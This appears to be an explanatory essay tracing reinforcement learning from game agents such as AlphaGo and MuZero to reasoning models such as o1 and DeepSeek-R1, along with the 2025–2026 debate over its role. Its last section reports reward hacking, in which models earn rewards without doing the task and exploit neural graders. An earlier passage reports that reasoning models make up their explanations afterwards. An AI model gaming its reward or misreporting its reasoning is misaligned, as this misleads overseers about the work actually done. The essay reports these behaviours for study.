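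MuZero's main uses outside games were in computing. When YouTube compresses a video, a program has to decide how much detail to keep in each frame. DeepMind turned this decision into a game, which MuZero won if it beat its own past average on the same video, first on staying within the size limit and then on picture quality. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that this cut the data needed by an average of 4 per cent on part of YouTube's live traffic. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) reports a saving of 6.28 per cent over the encoder's standard method in tests on 3,062 short clips.

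Dean also credits MuZero with a gain of about 4 per cent in memory allocation, the choice of what data to keep in a chip's small, fast memory. But Wang, Sazanovich and colleagues (2023) found in *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that MuZero alone made 60 programs only 0.59 per cent faster on average. The gain reached 4.05 per cent when they combined MuZero with rules experts had already written.

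These results show that MuZero's method transferred to tasks outside games, and an improvement of a few per cent is worth a lot to a company of Google's size. But engineers had to turn each task into a game first, and each trained system did only one job. DeepMind still hoped for a single algorithm that could optimise thousands of systems.

### What GPT-3 did differently

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a large language model. OpenAI had trained it on a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, a stage called pretraining. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on more than two dozen sets of language tasks without further training. They gave the model text containing an instruction or worked examples, usually 10 to 100, and let it continue. For example, the most likely continuation of "dog: chien, house: maison, cheese:" is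 "fromage", so the model translates "cheese" into French.

A single network, GPT-3, answered trivia questions, did three-digit arithmetic, unscrambled words and used made-up words in sentences. On one trivia test it scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several, which equalled or beat systems trained specially for the test. It did badly on some reading-comprehension tests and at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Either way, it could switch between many tasks, which no game agent had done.

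Predicting text gives this breadth mainly because of what the text contains. People write down translations, sums, recipes, legal arguments and computer code, and a model that predicts all of these well has to pick up something of how each is done. Web pages also contain many lists of questions with answers, so the model gets practice at working out a task from examples. A win-or-lose signal, by contrast, rewards only what helps to win the game. Text also provides more feedback than the result of a game. A game of Go ends in one result for about 150 moves, whereas a model gets 150 corrections from a passage of 150 word fragments. Self-play can provide richer feedback too, as AlphaGo Zero's search did for every move, but that feedback is still only about Go.

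Computing power was a smaller part of the difference. GPT-3's training took almost five times as much computation as OpenAI Five's, but OpenAI Five would not have learned a language from five times as much Dota. OpenAI had learned the value of scale partly from Dota, where it expected to need new algorithms but mainly needed more training. Four people, including OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, co-wrote both the OpenAI Five and GPT-3 papers.

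The essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the GPT-3 paper at first met with "much scoffing" about the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains. Opinion shifted once people tried the model that summer. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, published that August, Irpan (2020) moved his date for a 50 per cent chance of AI matching people at almost all economically valuable work from 2050 to 2045, and his date for a 10 per cent chance from 2045 to 2035. Deep reinforcement learning had improved a little faster than he expected, but learning from unlabelled data had improved "way faster". He had revised his forecast before people began experimenting with GPT-3, which then confirmed his change of mind.

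### The cherry on the cake

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, had predicted this division of labour in 2016. In a conference talk, he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data is the cake itself, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. He reasoned that a reward carries only a few bits of information, while predicting raw data can provide millions.

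Reinforcement learning survived as a small final stage in training language models. GPT-3 continued text, which is not always what a user wants, so OpenAI had people compare its answers, trained a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and used that prediction as the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model trained this way, the reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. The reinforcement learning algorithm was the same one used for OpenAI Five. OpenAI used the same general method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. In 2018, Irpan had listed this role among reinforcement learning's possible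 futures, as a finishing step for systems that had learned the basics in some other way.

### "Reward is Enough"

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the best-known defence of reinforcement learning in *Reward is Enough* (2021). They proposed that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. To maximise the food it eats, for instance, a squirrel has to see, remember where it hid its nuts and deal with other squirrels. They acknowledged the success of language models but doubted that predicting text could produce the full range of language skills, because people use language to get things done.

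On this view, AlphaGo was narrow because Go is a narrow world, and the remedy is a richer environment. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that reinforcement learning is narrow by nature. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues answered that a single number is the wrong kind of reward, since people and animals balance several goals, and an agent that can't represent them separately may be unsafe and slow to adapt when priorities change. They object more to the form of the reward than to its importance. The bigger weakness, which Silver and his colleagues conceded, is that they could not guarantee how much experience an agent would need. Their hypothesis may be true, but in 2021 nobody had an environment as rich as a squirrel's in which an agent could practise for thousands of years.

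### Gato and Cicero

In 2022, researchers tried to combine the two lines of research in two systems. DeepMind's Gato was a single network trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted images, words, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence and trained Gato to predict what came next, like a language model. Most of the training data for games and robots came from recordings of other agents, many of which had learned a single task by reinforcement learning. Gato was much more general than those agents, but it became general by imitating them.

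Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Self-play alone works poorly in this game, because agents that practise only with copies of themselves develop habits that human partners don't share. Cicero's planner, trained by self-play but held close to human behaviour, predicted what the other players would do and chose moves for Cicero and its partners. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then wrote messages to fit that plan, and filters removed those that were nonsensical or gave too much away. In 40 games of an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. Cicero combined planning with language, but it could do so only in Diplomacy.

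### The attacks on Go programs

In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that even Go programs had serious weaknesses. They trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman program built on AlphaZero's approach. In the final version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), this opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although amateurs could easily beat it. The opponent let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounded KataGo's encircling stones. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

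Self-play trains a program on the positions that copies of itself reach, and copies of KataGo rarely built the rings of stones used in the attacks. A program can therefore be very strong on average and still play terribly in unfamiliar positions. AlphaStar's developers had acknowledged a related gap in their tests, which did not measure whether people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. The attacks came too late to explain the move to language models, which have similar weaknesses. But they undermined the idea that a superhuman Go program must understand Go in the way its best human players do.

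### How participants explain the shift

Karpathy, who had been cautious about AlphaGo in 2017, called the field's early emphasis on games a "misstep" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had worked on OpenAI's Universe, a 2016 project to train agents on more than a thousand games, websites and other programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Irpan had heard by 2018 that Universe was "too difficult to solve". Karpathy said that an agent that starts by clicking at random almost never earns a reward, so it learns nothing however much computing it uses. Later agents could use a computer because they started from a language model that had already learned what a web page was for. His explanation came in hindsight, but it fits Irpan's account from the time, and it implies that OpenAI pursued the right goal with Universe but did so too early.

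Hassabis, by contrast, thought language models needed planning and problem-solving, which game research had studied for years. In June 2023 he told Wired that Gemini, the language model Google DeepMind was then developing, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. But DeepMind built the first Gemini models, released that December, through large-scale pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human preferences, as with ChatGPT.

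## Reinforcement learning returns in reasoning models, and the dispute over vindication, 2024 to 2026

Hassabis wanted to add AlphaGo's planning to language models, but OpenAI published a convincing result first. In September 2024 it released o1, a "reasoning model", meaning a language model that learns through reinforcement learning to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI tested it on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers. GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, solved 12 per cent of the 2024 problems. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74 per cent, and it reached 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. Its scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI kept most of the method secret.

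Noam Brown, one of the people behind o1, had previously worked on poker. In talks, he has described how his team's program lost to professionals in 2015. It played almost instantly, while the professionals stopped to think about hard decisions. When he let a program search for about 20 seconds in a hand, it improved as much as it would have if the model had been 100,000 times larger and trained for 100,000 times longer. Libratus, a program with better search, beat four professionals in 2017. Brown then worked on the Diplomacy program Cicero, and when he joined OpenAI in 2023 he announced that he would try to make the methods from these games general. He clearly brought with him the lesson that thinking time can replace a great deal of training, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether he also brought any of the poker algorithms.

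### How DeepSeek trained R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how to train a model about as strong as o1. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", the phrase Kai-Fu Lee had used for AlphaGo. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which Nature published in revised form that September, describes two models. After pretraining, the simpler one, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate.

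R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had only been through pretraining. For each training question, it wrote 16 answers, each with its reasoning first and the result at the end. A program then checked each result by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code on a set of tests. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. The model got a second reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but neither reward depended on the quality of the reasoning.

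DeepSeek scored each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If only the first of four answers in a group is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, ignoring the reward for format, and the average is 0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), which is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

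| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none to reward | 0 |

Training makes every word fragment more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. A rare success therefore counts for more than a routine one, and the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. Like the rule in AlphaGo's self-play, this one rewards bad steps in answers that happen to end well. DeepSeek limited how far one update could push the model and penalised it for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

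R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on 32 questions per step, answering each 16 times. That made about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, or 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its reasoning grew much longer, although no reward depended on length, and it began to write "wait" and go back over earlier steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment". In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, Zichen Liu and colleagues found that the base model made such remarks before any reinforcement learning.

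R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions. To make R1, the version intended for the public, DeepSeek added training on thousands of example solutions in a conversational style, further imitation training, and rewards from models of what people prefer. Reinforcement learning had made the system much better at checkable problems, but DeepSeek still needed human examples and preferences to make it useful for other tasks.

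### How close R1 is to AlphaZero

The name R1-Zero recalls AlphaGo Zero, but the resemblance is partial. AlphaZero started with random weights, whereas R1-Zero started with a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing. AlphaZero also played an opponent that improved as it did, so it always had games at the right level. R1-Zero had a fixed collection of questions, and once all 16 of its attempts at a question were correct, it could learn nothing more from that question.

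R1 also has no tree search. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search but could not make it work, according to the January 2025 version of its paper. A chess position offers a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses each fragment of text from more than 100,000 options. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre ones. DeepSeek also had trouble training a value network to judge half-finished solutions.

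Without search, R1-Zero rarely tries unlikely solutions. AlphaGo's search included a bonus for exploring, which led it to try move 37 despite a probability of 1 in 10,000. If R1-Zero gives a correct solution that same probability, the solution will appear in about one in every 625 groups of 16 answers. Like AlphaZero, however, R1 learns by trial and error on an enormous scale, with a reward that a program computes exactly.

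### The case for vindication

David Silver and Richard Sutton took DeepSeek's result as a sign that the field was returning to their approach. In their April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argued that human writing was running out as a source of progress and can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. An agent that had learned to reason from people 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed experiments to go beyond them. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions, with rewards such as a user's heart rate, an exam result or a measurement of carbon dioxide.

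Their best evidence was DeepMind's AlphaProof. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, which makes mathematics quite like a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is the next step, and Lean enforces the rules. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with Lean. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and their combined score was enough for a silver medal, although people had first translated the problems into Lean and some solutions took up to three days. AlphaProof uses both reinforcement learning and tree search, so it is much clearer evidence than R1 that AlphaZero's method transfers to mathematics.

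The rest of Silver and Sutton's programme is harder to accept. A Lean proof takes moments to check, but an agent that gives health advice has to wait months to find out whether the advice lowered someone's heart rate, and it can't try 5 million variations. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could learn to predict the effects of their actions and plan with those predictions, as MuZero did. That may work, but the agents would still need enough real experience to predict accurately.

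They also concede that agents that mastered games "did not leap the gap" from simulations to open-ended reality, and that most researchers switched to human data because it covered far more tasks. They argue that the field lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself in the switch. This is a narrower claim than saying that game research had been the right route all along.

Hassabis (2026) made a broader claim in *From games to biology and beyond*, his post for the tenth anniversary of the Lee Sedol match. He called AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, but also credited AlphaGo's approach for AlphaFold and for AlphaEvolve, which discovers algorithms. He added that Deep Think, a Gemini mode that reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad, used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo".

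That November, Dean accepted AlphaProof as a descendant of AlphaGo, but not AlphaFold or AlphaEvolve. She is right about AlphaEvolve too. It has a language model propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones, but the language model doesn't learn from the scores. This is a kind of search, but it is closer to breeding than to self-play. The phrase "inspired by", used of Deep Think, could mean almost anything. Hassabis runs the company that made all these systems, so it is not surprising that he defines AlphaGo's descendants broadly.

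### The case that pretraining did the work

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the opposite view in *The Second Half*, a blog post from April 2025. He divided reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge. Researchers had worked mostly on algorithms for decades, and OpenAI then put great effort into environments. Like Karpathy, Yao thought that projects such as Universe had failed because their agents lacked prior knowledge, which later came from language pretraining rather than from reinforcement learning.

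He thought this was especially important for reasoning. A thought changes nothing in the world by itself, and an agent could have endlessly many thoughts, so an agent that knows nothing would almost never stumble on a useful one. A language model has been trained on so many arguments that its first attempts are often sensible. DeepSeek's figures support this. With 15.6 per cent accuracy on problems as hard as the AIME, the base model would get an average of two or three answers right in a group of 16, so training had correct answers to reinforce from the start, whereas a network with random weights would have produced only nonsense.

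In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested how much reinforcement learning adds to what the base model can already do. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model solves problem A on 5 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent, while the model after reinforcement learning solves A on 90 per cent and never solves B. The second model looks far better when each gets one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99 per cent chance of solving B, so it covers more problems.

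Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made several models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were given enough attempts. The range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Their successful reasoning was already present in the base models' occasional answers. Six popular reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers did add new ways of reasoning.

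Reliability matters a lot, because a model that is right once in 50 tries is of little use to someone who can't check its answers. But if reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, it does much less than it did for AlphaZero.

Later work suggests that this limit isn't fixed. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, which included logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, but on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve still narrowed, as Yue and colleagues had found. *Curriculum Reinforcement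 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports gains beyond the base model, from controlling the order of the training problems. Reinforcement learning can probably teach a language model new skills if it runs for long enough on suitable problems. But the model in *ProRL* had already learned from R1's answers, so its training built on a great deal of earlier knowledge.

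### What reasoning models may still lack

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, believes that language models still lack the most important part of AlphaGo, the separate search that overrode the network's first impression and found move 37. He argued this in an MIT Technology Review essay in autumn 2026, which 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026) summarises. A reasoning model's intermediate steps come from the same next-word prediction as its answer, so in his view they only extend the intuition. Graepel also complained that these models keep no explicit record of their beliefs and confidence levels, that their knowledge and reasoning are mixed together in the same weights, and that they often make up their explanations afterwards. Yann LeCun agreed that real reasoning has to involve search.

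David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that the three complaints also apply to people, and asked whether he himself could reason by that standard. Graepel answered that people reason badly without help, better with pen and paper, and really well only when they follow the scientific method. Duvenaud said that language models with similar tools should then count as reasoning too, and wondered whether this was what Graepel planned to build.

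Duvenaud made the stronger argument. Graepel's own design uses language models to suggest steps and carry them out with tools, while a separate judge accepts a claim only if the evidence supports it. AlphaGo is also an odd model for reasoning that people can audit. Its search tree lists the moves it considered, but its judgement of each position is a number from a network whose workings are as hard to inspect as a language model's. Graepel's point about unreliability is stronger. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) mentions evidence that reasoning models can fail even when they have the right algorithm and enough computation to follow it. Such failures matter less in mathematics, where people can check the proof, than in medicine, where a doctor may have only the explanation to rely on.

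Sutton objects that language models stop learning once their training ends. In October 2026 he put them at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though the fraction is more a figure of speech than a measurement. He and Javed, his former student, think an agent has to keep correcting what it knows because the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator. The objection also applies to AlphaZero, whose network stopped changing when its training ended.

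These critics have money at stake. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first round in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, and later hired three of Silver's colleagues from AlphaStar. Constantin (2026), in *Metis Reasoning*, reports that Graepel's company, Metis Reasoning, opened in October with a white paper that referred to problems "no amount of scaling can solve". Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, in July to found Oak Lab with Javed. Silver, Graepel and Sutton all gain if investors believe that language models are missing something, though the companies that sell language models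 have far more money at stake in the opposite view. Silver and Sutton had already defended reinforcement learning in "Reward is Enough" in 2021, so the new companies probably follow from their opinions and not the other way round.

### Evidence from 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. The proof is a far greater discovery than move 37, and it makes it hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have written.

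The proof doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Claude was also pretrained on centuries of written mathematics, and nobody has published a comparison with either kind of training removed. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, also credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment without separating their effects.

Chess proved surprisingly hard for language models. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a post on a York University website, gives results from a benchmark called ChessBench. In July 2026 the best model on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 1149 Elo, about the level of a casual player, and forfeited up to 8.5 per cent of its games by making illegal moves. When Claude Opus was given a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8 to 73 per cent, so much of the difficulty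 seems to be working out which moves are legal. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after these tests and may well play better.

Princeton researchers got a small language model to 2697 Elo by connecting it to a network from a chess engine. Without that network, it was rated 514 and lost all 32 games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). In the summer of 2026, the most general AI systems would have lost to an ordinary club player, although Hofstadter had once expected the best chess program to be a general intelligence.

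A general system can also play a game by writing a program to play it. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave language models an hour each to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall, but won only 7 per cent of their games against the three strongest programs written by people. Even so, a model that can write a working StarCraft player in an hour, and can also do thousands of other tasks, has a kind of generality that AlphaStar never had.

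### Rewards that no program can compute

A language model can also learn to earn its reward without doing the task well, like the robot arm in Irpan's example that tipped a block over instead of stacking it. Board games largely avoid this problem because the rules decide who has won, rather than a judge's opinion. Mathematics in Lean is nearly as safe. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only rewards computed by fixed rules because it had seen models learn to exploit neural networks used as graders. When it later trained R1 to be helpful, it used preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, since using them for longer risked the same exploitation. Yet no program can compute whether medical advice is wise or a report is fair, so developers have to rely on the judgement of people or other models for such tasks.
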